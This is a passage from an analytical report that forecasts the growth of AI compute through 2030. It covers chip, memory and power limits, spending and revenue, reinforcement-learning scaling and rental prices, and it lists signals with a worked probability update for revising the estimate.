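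Spending has since exceeded even the forecast without delays. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, whereas 2.2-fold growth from 2025 would have meant about $35 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that hyperscaler capex had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, in line with an earlier projection. Meta's Hyperion site is also now scheduled earlier than Epoch AI expected in 2025, when it was planned at more than 1.5 GW and expected in late 2029 or 2030. The current schedule has 3.7 million H100e running there by January 2028.

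This is a weak test because the rule adds only about half a year of delay between $15 billion and $50 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, which doesn't require new factories.

A better reason to doubt the forecast is that investors do not always wait for returns before committing money. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel explained that customers contract for most compute well before anyone builds it. The cloud company then borrows against these contracts in the credit markets, so lenders rely on the contract while the developer waits for the returns. Longer lead times would still slow growth, because developers order more cautiously the further ahead they have to guess their revenue.

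Builders can also shorten lead times. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has funding. Epoch AI considered these possibilities, along with heavy government spending and robots on building sites, and still expected lead times to rise.

### Packaging, memory and power

Lead times matter most for parts that AI companies cannot get by outbidding other industries. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic, the processors themselves. A chip designer short of processor wafers can outbid phone makers for them, but one short of packaging or HBM has to wait for suppliers to expand because there are almost no other buyers to outbid.

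According to Epoch AI, packaging was the first input to run short, in late 2024 and early 2025. AI chips need a process in which TSMC sets the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The shortage has since moved to memory. Epoch AI found that packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent of AI chip component spending between early 2024 and late 2025, while memory's share rose. TrendForce forecasts that memory supply will grow 27 per cent in 2027, the lowest growth rate forecast for any major input.

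The slack in processor wafers will not last long either. TSMC projects that AI's demand for wafers will grow 1.8-fold a year. If AI chips used 12 per cent of advanced logic in 2025, by 2028 they would need 70 per cent of the world's 2025 output (0.12 × 1.8³). More wafers would then have to come from new factories, the slowest item in Epoch AI's table.

Dylan Patel thinks the machines inside those factories will limit how fast compute grows. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on the German firm Carl Zeiss for their mirrors. He expects ASML to make about 100 of these machines in 2030. His forecast of the power capacity the industry adds each year starts higher than Amodei's and ends at about a third of it.

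| Year | Amodei | Dylan Patel | Growth in Dylan Patel's figure | The same growth in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | 30 GW | | |
| 2027 | 30–40 GW | 50 GW | 1.7× | 2.3× |
| 2028 | 100 GW | 70 GW | 1.4× | 2.0× |
| 2029 | 300 GW | 90–100 GW | 1.3–1.4× | 1.8–2.0× |

The last column assumes that the work chips do per watt will keep increasing by a factor of about 1.4 each year. On these numbers, additions roughly double every year, and Dylan Patel called his 2028 figure an upper bound.

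Dwarkesh Patel objected that suppliers have an enormous incentive to do better. He estimated that $6 billion of factory spending is enough to produce a gigawatt of chips every year. If each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, the chips made in the first five years earn about $1.5 trillion in that time. These inputs are rough, since he had an AI model work out the tooling cost from SemiAnalysis data, and $100 billion is twice the highest revenue per gigawatt that Dylan Patel attributes to Anthropic. But halving the revenue still leaves more than $100 for every dollar spent on the factory, before other costs.

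Dylan Patel agreed that suppliers would respond, but not within the next three years. A shortage of compute raises prices at the cloud companies first, and the signal takes a long time to reach a mirror maker such as Carl Zeiss, which had only recently accepted that it needed to supply mirrors for 100 machines a year. Patel had earlier estimated that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory, so several industries have to expand together. Higher prices therefore make faster expansion likely in the 2030s but have much less effect on supply in 2028.

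If additions kept tripling, electricity would become the hardest limit. The United States uses 400 to 500 GW on average. The 300 GW that Amodei gives for 2029 would, at full load, add about two thirds of that in one year. Dylan Patel puts America's share of new AI capacity at 70 per cent, which would mean 210 GW, or about 200 power stations of 1,000 MW, the largest common size. According to Epoch AI, stations of 100 to 1,000 MW have taken two to six years to build.

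The power supply looks better at the scale expected for 2026 and 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which forecasters expected AI to use 7.4 per cent of US electricity, or around 33 GW, by the end of 2030. On Dylan Patel's numbers, US sites built in 2026 and 2027 alone would add 56 GW of capacity, and could draw 33 GW while running at 60 per cent. Either he is too optimistic, or builders are finding power about three years sooner than the forecasters expected.

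Some obstacles are political. Dylan Patel mentioned a data-centre ban in New York, moratoriums in Texas and an attempt in Ohio to make builders pay their neighbours' property taxes. He expects these restrictions to reduce supply and raise the price of what remains. He also said traders have been buying gas turbines to resell, a sign of how scarce generating equipment has become.

### When budgets stop rising

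Suppose that the chips and the power are available. Somebody still has to pay for them, and Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, worked out what happens when the sums stop growing. He followed the computers that developers use for their largest training runs:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which together could do 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
2. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with a speed of about 1.1 × 10²¹. That is roughly 160 times as much in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.
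3. The 2024 generation of training systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion and Abilene would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, so cost was rising 2.35-fold a year.
4. At that pace a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

Nesov thought the first sum borderline plausible. He did not think anyone would pay the second unless AI had become far more useful by then. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as a dollar buys more of it, about 1.4-fold a year. From 2022 to 2028 the largest systems would have become 2,000 times as fast, and repeating that would take until about 2050:

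ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 = 22.6 years

The size of the drop matters more than the exact date. If price-performance improves 49 per cent a year, as it has since 2023, the wait is 19 years. Commenters on the post argued that Nvidia's margins would shrink in a stagnant market, but Nesov calculated that removing them entirely would shorten the wait by less than three years. Another commenter, who started from chip production instead of budgets, expected growth of 1.56-fold a year, which gives a wait of 17 years. All of these rates are at most about half the threefold rate.

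So far the largest sites have kept to Nesov's path. Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100e in November 2026, is somewhat ahead of what he expected from Abilene. But his 2028 system would be equivalent to 15 million H100s, and Hyperion, the largest site currently scheduled, will have about a quarter of that in January 2028. Even with unlimited funds, developers would have to link several sites to stay on the path.

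The same logic applies to the whole economy, as Amodei accepts. On a threefold path, yearly spending would reach a tenth of world output around 2031. The usual reply is that AI will make the economy grow faster. But if world output grew by 20 per cent a year, the top of the range Amodei has in mind and a rate no large economy has sustained, that would delay the point by only about a year, to around 2032. To remove the limit, the economy would have to double every year along with the spending. Dwarkesh Patel expects that to happen eventually, once machines can do the work of people, but not within five years.

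Dylan Patel's own model includes a limit of this kind. It shows about $11 trillion of capex from 2024 to 2029, with $6 trillion from companies' cash and $5 trillion from borrowing. So much debt would push up interest rates. He guessed that Meta, which has recently borrowed at 5 to 6 per cent, might pay 8 per cent. On $5 trillion, the difference between 5.5 and 8 per cent is $125 billion a year in interest. Other borrowers, including banks, home buyers and indebted governments, would also pay more, and he expects them to press politicians to slow the building. Even $11 trillion only about doubles the H100e added each year.

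The stronger reply is that AI revenue has grown quickly. Nesov's slowdown depends on AI not achieving great commercial success by about 2029, which looks less likely than when he wrote. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from under $9 billion in November 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026. A $770 billion system is about 20 GW at today's building cost and would rent for $200 billion to $300 billion a year. At $1.50 of revenue for each dollar of compute, a developer renting it would need annual sales of $300 billion to $450 billion. That is four to six times Anthropic's October level, which is a lot for 2030 but no longer absurd.

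A few more years of rising budgets would delay the drop to hardware-only growth but not prevent it. One commenter on Nesov's post thought that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn to use the chips they already have.

### Whether the compute earns enough

Budgets rise only while investors expect to be repaid. Goldman Sachs strategists think AI users would have to spend $1 trillion a year for hyperscalers to earn strong returns, and users still spend far less than that. Dylan Patel expects the leading developers to take in hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, against roughly $2 trillion of capex.

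He also gives a reason for optimism, which is that Anthropic's yearly revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million. That revenue must refer only to the capacity that serves customers. He estimates that developers use about 40 per cent of their compute that way, which brings revenue down to $20 million per megawatt overall. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts imply nearly the same figure ($1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, at $12.5 million a megawatt). At this rate, revenue of $1 trillion would need about 20 GW serving customers and 50 GW in total, which the industry could build within two years on his forecast. Nobody knows whether customers would buy that much at the same price.

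Revenue per megawatt depends on having a model that others cannot match. Dylan Patel worried that developers were holding back their best models for safety reasons and that freely available ones were catching up. He cited OpenAI's Astra as an example, though by mid-September Epoch AI had ranked GPT-6 Astra first on its capabilities index. He also expects developers to move compute from customers to research as revenue per megawatt rises. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that if each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, a developer with 20 GW would give up $200 billion a year by shifting a tenth of it to training. Shareholders of a newly listed company may not accept that for long.

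They would have more reason to object if extra compute improved models less than it used to. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, makes this case about reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers are right. Ord compared RL with letting a finished model think for longer. Using charts published by OpenAI, he found that 100 times more computation per answer typically lifts a model's score on a hard test from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same gain from RL takes 10,000 times more training computation.

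He then compared RL with pretraining. Each new GPT up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Earlier research suggests that a 100-fold rise in pretraining compute improves a model about as much as a 1,000-fold rise in computation per answer. If RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten for the same gain, six rather than three, then an improvement the size of one GPT generation takes a million times more RL compute.

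RL nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, because developers started from almost none. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RL between OpenAI's o1 and o3 raises the total by only about a tenth. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, which xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested it already did, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A millionfold increase on Grok 4 would use five years of the world's electricity production. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 that would add little to the total.

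The evidence for this is thin in places. OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of its main chart, so Ord relied on the slope of the line. Comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5 did fit the pattern. Nesov reported a finding that also supports this. When researchers gave models many attempts at each problem, the versions without RL training overtook the trained ones somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, as if RL mostly made existing abilities easier to draw out.

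Models have kept improving since Ord wrote. Epoch AI scored GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 152 on its capabilities index, GPT-5.5 at 160 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September. The scores don't isolate the contribution of RL. More pretraining may also improve models more than Ord assumed. By Nesov's figures, the models of 2024 used only about 15 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, well short of the usual 100-fold increase, and Abilene is the first site big enough for an increase that large.

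Pretraining also faces a shortage of text. Many current models activate only a small part of their parameters for each word, which saves compute but requires more data. Nesov estimated that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would ideally use 400 trillion words and word fragments, more than the 240 trillion in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The 2028 system would ideally use 1,400 trillion. Training on the same text about five times works nearly as well as training on new text, and up to 15 repetitions still help somewhat. Bengio and colleagues add that video could supply 100 to 1,000 times as much material as high-quality text, though a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph. They also note that models can write their own training problems in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

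Ord's argument is a stronger reason to expect slower growth in training runs than in total compute. If longer thinking is the cheaper way to get better answers, developers will want more inference compute, which they need for every question rather than once per model, as with training. Whether they can pay for it depends on how much users want those answers.

### Token demand and supply

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that users' demand for AI is growing much faster than the supply of chips. Its figures count tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI estimated supply by calculating how fast the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, could run Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Arithmetic speed limits how fast a chip reads a request, and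 memory speed limits how fast it writes the answer. The theoretical speeds were on average about five times those measured in 111 test runs, so Epoch AI adjusted the calculation to fit the tests.

They found that the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if a typical request was 8,000 tokens long, 6 billion at 25,000 tokens and 500 million at 128,000, a length common when AI agents work on large programs. Capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year. Demand was harder to measure, but Google's token count and the worldwide total compiled by the newsletter Exponential View had both been growing about tenfold a year.

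If both rates held, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year. This is the best answer to anyone who expects empty data centres, but it needs three corrections.

Demand starts far below supply. Exponential View's total of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter is about 5 billion a second, most of them read rather than written by models. If models read eight tokens for each one they wrote, they wrote about 560 million a second, less than 3 per cent of what the Blackwell chips could write at that request length. Even with demand growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, closing the gap would take over three years. The shortage of 2026 must therefore be due in large part to models larger than Kimi, long requests, and the chips that developers keep for research.

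Models also need less compute each year for the same quality of answer. If that efficiency triples annually, as Dwarkesh Patel assumes, ten times as many tokens need only 3.3 times as much compute, an increase that supply was already providing. It is unclear from token counts whether people are using large models more or switching to small ones, and Epoch AI calls this a main uncertainty.

The last correction is to the growth in supply. Epoch AI's newer measure puts one-year growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold, above the May estimate.

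Prices are better evidence of a shortage than token counts, because they reflect what buyers will give up. Rents for AI chips rose in early 2026, and Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and later paid extra for short-term compute. Dylan Patel says SpaceX has rented out chips for $25 million to $40 million a megawatt, and at the upper price a year's rent would cover the cost of building the site. He expects most compute to keep renting for less than $20 million a megawatt, because builders need to sign a customer early to borrow.

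Developers also add to demand for compute through their own research. In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace cannot last, since it would multiply usage more than 4,000-fold in a year, but it shows that developers could use a lot of compute even if sales slowed. They would then depend on that research paying off later.

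### Whether growth is feasible until 2030

Bengio and colleagues examined the physical limits and concluded that compute for the largest training runs could keep growing at current rates until about 2030. The largest run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW, and they think American power projects can probably support 10 GW, spread over connected sites. They also cite an analysis which found that there could be enough chips by 2030 for a run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, ten times more than the trend requires. One reason is that a single company could hold 10 to 40 per cent of the world's AI chips.

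This supports a lower growth rate than it seems to. The trend projects a training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, which is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 400 times the estimate for Grok 4 in July 2025. A developer could get there by the end of 2030 with threefold growth a year. The headline forecast of 125-fold growth in training compute by 2030 works out to 2.6-fold a year over five years, although Bengio and colleagues also note that fivefold annual growth over the same period would give about 3,000-fold.

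Their conclusion also covers one run at one company, and the company can enlarge that run by using more of the chips it already has. The conclusion is weak evidence about whether suppliers can triple the compute they add each year.

Developers may not want runs that large, either. Dylan Patel says that Anthropic pretrained Mythos, one of its strongest models, on less than 200 MW for about two months, although it had gigawatts available. If the run used Blackwell chips at 40 per cent of peak speed, it took very roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4. His reasons included the difficulty of coordinating many sites and the small benefit of generating more practice material for RL.

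Bengio and colleagues treat money as the main uncertainty. They warned in February that companies might sharply cut their investments of hundreds of billions of dollars if these failed to produce revenue, which would end the fivefold growth in training compute. Revenue has grown a lot since then, so that outcome is less likely in the next year or two.

### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

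If compute growth does slow, AI itself would probably improve more slowly, and that could reduce the revenue that pays for more compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the size of the effect on METR's time horizon for software tasks. Their model has two parts, in which every growth rate is a rate of change in the logarithm:

growth in time horizon = 0.45 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

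growth in algorithmic efficiency = a constant × growth in experimental compute

The 0.45 comes from the researchers' test on two families of models. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. Threefold annual growth in compute would keep the horizon's doubling time at around seven or eight months, while 1.5-fold growth would stretch it to about 20 months.

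If spending follows OpenAI's forecast and growth after 2030 stays at its 2029–2030 rate, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability four years later than the trend implies, and with 80 per cent reliability seven years later. Week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability would be delayed by only about two years. Easier milestones are delayed less because they fall within the years of fast growth.

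Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten these delays. When the researchers assumed that extra compute helps less as models grow, which fitted their data slightly better, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. When they assumed that human researchers also help improve algorithms, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Their spending forecast dates from September 2025, but OpenAI's later target for 2030 also implies a slowdown.

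The delays would shrink if AI systems took over much of the work of finding better algorithms, a possibility the model rules out. OpenAI's researchers are using coding agents far more each month, so they evidently find them useful, but spending on agents cannot measure how much the agents speed up the discovery of new algorithms.

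## Evidence that would raise or lower the growth estimate

A memory shortage, a late data centre or a budget that stops rising would each appear in public figures before it changed the world's total compute. To use those figures, a reader first needs to specify which quantity the estimate covers, its unit and its current growth rate. Epoch AI's current growth rates range from 2.5-fold a year for compute additions to fivefold for the training compute of leading language models. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the other, because a developer can enlarge a training run without new chips.

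The table converts the growth rate for compute additions, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), into numbers that companies report. It assumes that a dollar spent on chips will keep buying 49 per cent more performance each year, and it starts from the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026.

| Growth in compute additions | Per quarter | Growth in spending needed | Per quarter | The four companies' capex in 2027 |
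|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 19% | 1.3× a year | 8% | $1.0 trillion |
| 2.5× a year (now) | 26% | 1.7× a year | 14% | $1.2 trillion |
| 3× a year | 32% | 2× a year | 19% | $1.5 trillion |

New figures should change the estimate only if they differ from what the current growth rate predicts. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion on capex in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, so the total, though large, was no reason to change a forecast.

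### Seven signals, earliest first

Orders for parts and factories give the earliest evidence of a change in compute growth, and training runs give the latest, because outsiders learn a run's size only after the model is released, if at all.

Company accounts and Epoch AI's estimates cover most of the evidence listed. Rental prices come from several publishers. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes for three Nvidia chips, and the firm's *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) introduced a monthly index of one-year H100 contracts. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy began publishing daily prices for four Nvidia chips under its Platts brand.

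| Signal | Where to find it, and how often | Latest reading | Points to faster growth | Points to slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and factory investment | Nvidia and TSMC results, quarterly | Nvidia expects to use $203 billion of ordered parts and capacity in fiscal 2028; analysts expect TSMC to invest $75 billion in 2027 | Nvidia's figure passes $240 billion; TSMC plans over $90 billion | Nvidia's figure drops below $160 billion; TSMC plans no more than 2026's $64 billion |
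| Capex guidance | Hyperscalers' earnings calls, quarterly | $720–740 billion for four companies in 2026 | About $1.5 trillion or more for 2027 | $1 trillion or less for 2027 |
| Site construction | Epoch AI's data-centre tracker, irregular | Largest site 1.5 million H100e; Hyperion due at 3.7 million by January 2028 | A site of over 5 million H100e due by then | Hyperion and Cedar Rapids both slip past mid-2028 |
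| Chip sales | Epoch AI's estimates, quarterly | Additions growing 2.5× a year | 3× a year for two quarters running | Under 2× a year for two quarters running |
| Rental prices | SemiAnalysis and S&P Global Energy, hourly to monthly | Newest Nvidia chips down about 10% in November | One-year prices hold or rise while chip sales grow | One-year prices fall over 10% a quarter, twice running |
| Developers' compute bills | Anthropic's accounts, quarterly; OpenAI's through the press | Anthropic's bill about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Over $14 billion in the fourth quarter | Under $12 billion in the fourth quarter |
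| Disclosed training runs | Epoch AI, when a developer releases details | Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, July 2025 | A run of over 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by July 2027 | A disclosed record under 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then |

Several of these thresholds follow from the growth rates in the first table. Nvidia's sales would have to double in fiscal 2028 for its compute to triple, which would require about $240 billion of parts at its expected cost of goods. Anthropic's bill would reach $14 billion if it kept growing fourfold a year, and $12 billion if it only doubled each year. The thresholds for training runs extrapolate from Grok 4's training compute at fivefold and threefold annual growth. A lack of disclosures about new training runs should not lower that estimate.

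An old chip's rent normally falls by about a third a year, or nearly 10 per cent a quarter. The rental threshold allows for this, so only a faster fall is a warning.

Epoch AI calculates chip sales largely from Nvidia's revenue, so a strong Nvidia quarter and a strong Epoch AI estimate that follows it count as one piece of evidence. Capex guidance from the five hyperscalers covers the companies that own most AI compute, about 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But it leaves out Nvidia's faster-growing customers, so weak guidance could overstate a slowdown. Estimates of how much memory, packaging and advanced logic AI chips use could show a shortage forming, but the series in Epoch AI's *Methodology* stops at the end of 2025, so it is too old to give any warning now.

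### The schedule of the largest sites

Permits and satellite images make progress at the largest sites fairly easy to check. Epoch AI's schedule dates from June 2026, except for the Colossus 2 reading, which is from November.

| Site | Main user | Capacity (H100e) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1.5 million | Running |
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
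| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not known | 3.5 million | November 2027 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million | January 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI | 2.0 million | January 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1.7 million | March 2028 |

Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The record for the largest site will therefore stay roughly flat for most of a year, and because this pause is already expected, it would not be new evidence of a slowdown. Hyperion would then bring the record closer to the 3.3-fold trend, but still slightly below it. That trend reaches about 5 million H100e in January 2028.

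If only Hyperion were late, the record would be 3.5 million, at Cedar Rapids, and growth between November 2026 and January 2028 would be 2.1-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. If Cedar Rapids were also late, the record would be 2 million and growth would be only 1.3-fold a year.

Some sites are due earlier and will test the schedule. Stargate UAE should open with 250,000 H100e in December 2026, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should double to about 890,000 in February 2027, and Lake Mariner, one of the sites that lenders are financing for Anthropic, should reach 470,000 in March. If several of these run late, that would be a better reason to lower the growth estimate than a press report about one troubled project. Short delays mean little, because even for record sites that already exist, Epoch AI expects its dates to be off by more than three months about a fifth of the time. Its tracker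 is also a poor guide to the total, because it covered only about 26 per cent of the world's AI compute in March 2026.

### What rental prices show

The price per GPU-hour is what a customer pays to rent one AI chip for an hour. Most renting happens under private contracts, and parts of the market react to demand at different speeds. SemiAnalysis explains that providers seldom change their fixed prices for short rentals, so changes in demand first affect the share of chips in use. Contracts of four or five years go mostly to AI developers, which reserve 50 megawatts or more. One-year contracts are the most sensitive to demand because they attract smaller customers and demand that the big buyers cannot place elsewhere. The one-year price of an Nvidia H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

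A single series should never mix different indexes of H100 rental prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual transactions averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Switching from transaction prices to advertised prices would therefore create a false 29 per cent rise.

GPU rents rose steeply for most of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 160 per cent for Nvidia's H200, 120 per cent for the newer B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. Rents fell in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* gives the details of that report. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, Trading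 Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* and Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* also report the fall.

| What fell | By how much | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 and GB300 contracts | 10% in November | SemiAnalysis survey | Trading Center |
| B300 | 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 | Index of over 200 providers | The Business Times |
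| B200 on demand | 8.8%, 8 to 24 November | Ornn price tracker | NOWnews |
| Blackwell leases of 3–5 years | Up to 20% below October | One company's own deals | NOWnews |
| Multi-year leases on some advanced chips | 30–40% in a few weeks | One unnamed executive | NOWnews |
| SpaceX's smaller Blackwell clusters | 20–35% | SemiAnalysis report | Sen |

The broad indexes of chip rental prices fell by 7 to 10 per cent, and reports of larger falls are based on single companies or a single source. Part of the fall came from new American export rules rather than weaker demand for AI. The rules stopped Asian data centres from renting to Chinese customers, and their owners offered the spare chips to American customers. The B300 was still renting for 58 per cent more than a year earlier. Musk said that prices were rising for large, well-connected clusters and falling only for blocks of fewer than about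 5,000 chips. He sells both, so his account needs checking against signed contracts.

Rental prices for AI chips are hard to interpret without chip sales data. Early in 2026, a sharp rise in memory costs led server makers to raise prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud operators postponed new clusters. Rents rose partly because less supply was arriving, which is a sign of slower growth. In November, rents fell while Nvidia's sales were setting records, which looks more like supply catching up. A fall in both rents and chip sales would be worrying.

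*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) points out that token prices have moved in the opposite direction from rents. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). At that price, AI companies must sell about 2.5 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cites two trackers of AI spending, which showed that usage had not grown enough to offset the lower prices and that total spending had stalled. Both trackers cover only part of the market, but stalled spending would threaten future orders more than a 10 per cent dip in rents.

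### False alarms

A lull between chip generations can look like a lasting slowdown. In October, Epoch AI reported hints of such a slowdown, but its data end before Nvidia's first Rubin sales.

The jump in Google's TPUs is the same effect in the other direction. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with 2 million H100e of combined computing power, twice as much as in the second quarter. If the industry was on its 2.5-fold path, all suppliers together added roughly 1.9 million H100e more in the third quarter than in the second, and TPUs would account for over half of that increase. Broadcom's revenue from all AI chips was rising much more slowly. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) gives a forecast of 30 per cent growth from one quarter to the next.

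Differences in quarter length can also distort revenue growth. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, 12 per cent above the previous quarter's $115.8 billion. But Observer notes that the quarter has an extra week, so weekly revenue would rise only 4 per cent. In the following quarter, revenue would drop by 7 per cent even if weekly sales did not change.

Spending can rise because component prices rise, so higher spending isn't reliable evidence of compute growth until it is checked against the H100e estimate for the same quarter.

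Growth in gigawatts understates growth in H100e. If a company's new chips are typical, its computing speed triples in a year when its power capacity grows 2.1-fold. Its growth can therefore seem to slow when it switches from reporting chips to reporting power.

Announced deals are the easiest evidence to read too much into. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, Broadcom's two financings so far would buy chips for only about 3 GW of its 20 GW programme. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the first deal covers 1 GW. It is safer to count capacity when someone has paid for it, and to count it separately when it starts running.

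### Reading a cancelled or delayed project

When a company drops or postpones a project, four questions decide how much the news matters:

1. Had anyone bought the chips? If not, the project was probably never in the estimate.
2. Where will the chips go instead? Chips that move to another site still count as installed compute.
3. Why did it happen? Missing power or permits slow growth even when demand is strong, while a missing tenant is evidence about demand.
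4. How large was it compared with the year's additions?

Sen reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and that SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below a recorded market price of $6.53. This does not change the world's compute, because the chips exist and will probably run for somebody else. They are about 4 per cent of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and Musk says that Anthropic may want 10 GW more. The discount is evidence about rents and weak evidence about whether SpaceX can keep its tenants.

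Removing even one of the biggest sites would lower growth slightly. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, suppliers would add about 83 million H100e in 2027. Without Hyperion's 3.7 million, growth that year would fall only to 2.4-fold.

A delay that hits every project lowers measured growth for only one year if it doesn't lengthen. Suppose all new capacity starts arriving three months late and the delay stays at three months. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the world has 20 per cent less compute than expected at the end of the first year (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5^0.25), so measured growth drops to 2-fold. It returns to 2.5-fold the next year. A reader therefore needs at least two years of data to tell a single delay from one that keeps lengthening.

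### A worked update

Suppose a reader gives equal odds to installed compute growing 2-fold, 2.5-fold or 3-fold a year. A new estimate then puts the past year's growth at 2.6-fold, the figure Epoch AI measured most recently.

How far this should move the odds depends on how accurate the measurement is. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's H100 sales in early 2024 has a 90 per cent range from 15 per cent below its central figure to 18 per cent above. Other chips are less certain. For illustration, take a typical error of 15 per cent (one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale). The weight for each growth rate is then

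weight = exp(−½ × (ln(2.6 ÷ assumed growth) ÷ 0.15)²)

and dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the new odds.

| Assumed growth | Odds before | How wrong the 2.6× would have to be | Weight | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 33% | 30% too high | 0.22 | 12% |
| 2.5× | 33% | 4% too high | 0.97 | 53% |
| 3× | 33% | 13% too low | 0.63 | 35% |

The estimate makes twofold growth unlikely but barely distinguishes 2.5-fold from threefold, because a 13 per cent error is common. Someone who began with 50 per cent on threefold growth and 25 per cent on each of the other two rates would end with 52 per cent on threefold after this one year of data.

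Whether a second year of data helps depends on what it shows. The next table starts from the probabilities of 12, 53 and 35 per cent and assumes that the second year's error is independent of the first year's.

| Growth measured in the second year | Odds of 2× | Odds of 2.5× | Odds of 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | 13% | 75% | 12% |
| 2.6× | 3% | 68% | 29% |
| 2.9× | Under 1% | 49% | 51% |

Comparing the total at the start with the total two years later often gives a better estimate than comparing one year with the next. If the errors come from measuring the stock at each date, an error in the middle year's total makes growth look too fast in one year and too slow in the other, but doesn't affect the two-year comparison. Growth of 2.6-fold in both years comes to 6.8-fold, whereas annual growth of 2-fold, 2.5-fold and 3-fold would give 4-fold, 6.25-fold and 9-fold. With the same 15 per cent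 error, the probabilities of those three rates become less than 1 per cent, 84 per cent and 16 per cent.

More years of data do not remove an error that grows steadily. The calculation also assumes a constant growth rate. The thresholds for capex and site construction are useful partly because they would reveal a change in that rate before the end of the second year.

### Signs that a capital plan is failing

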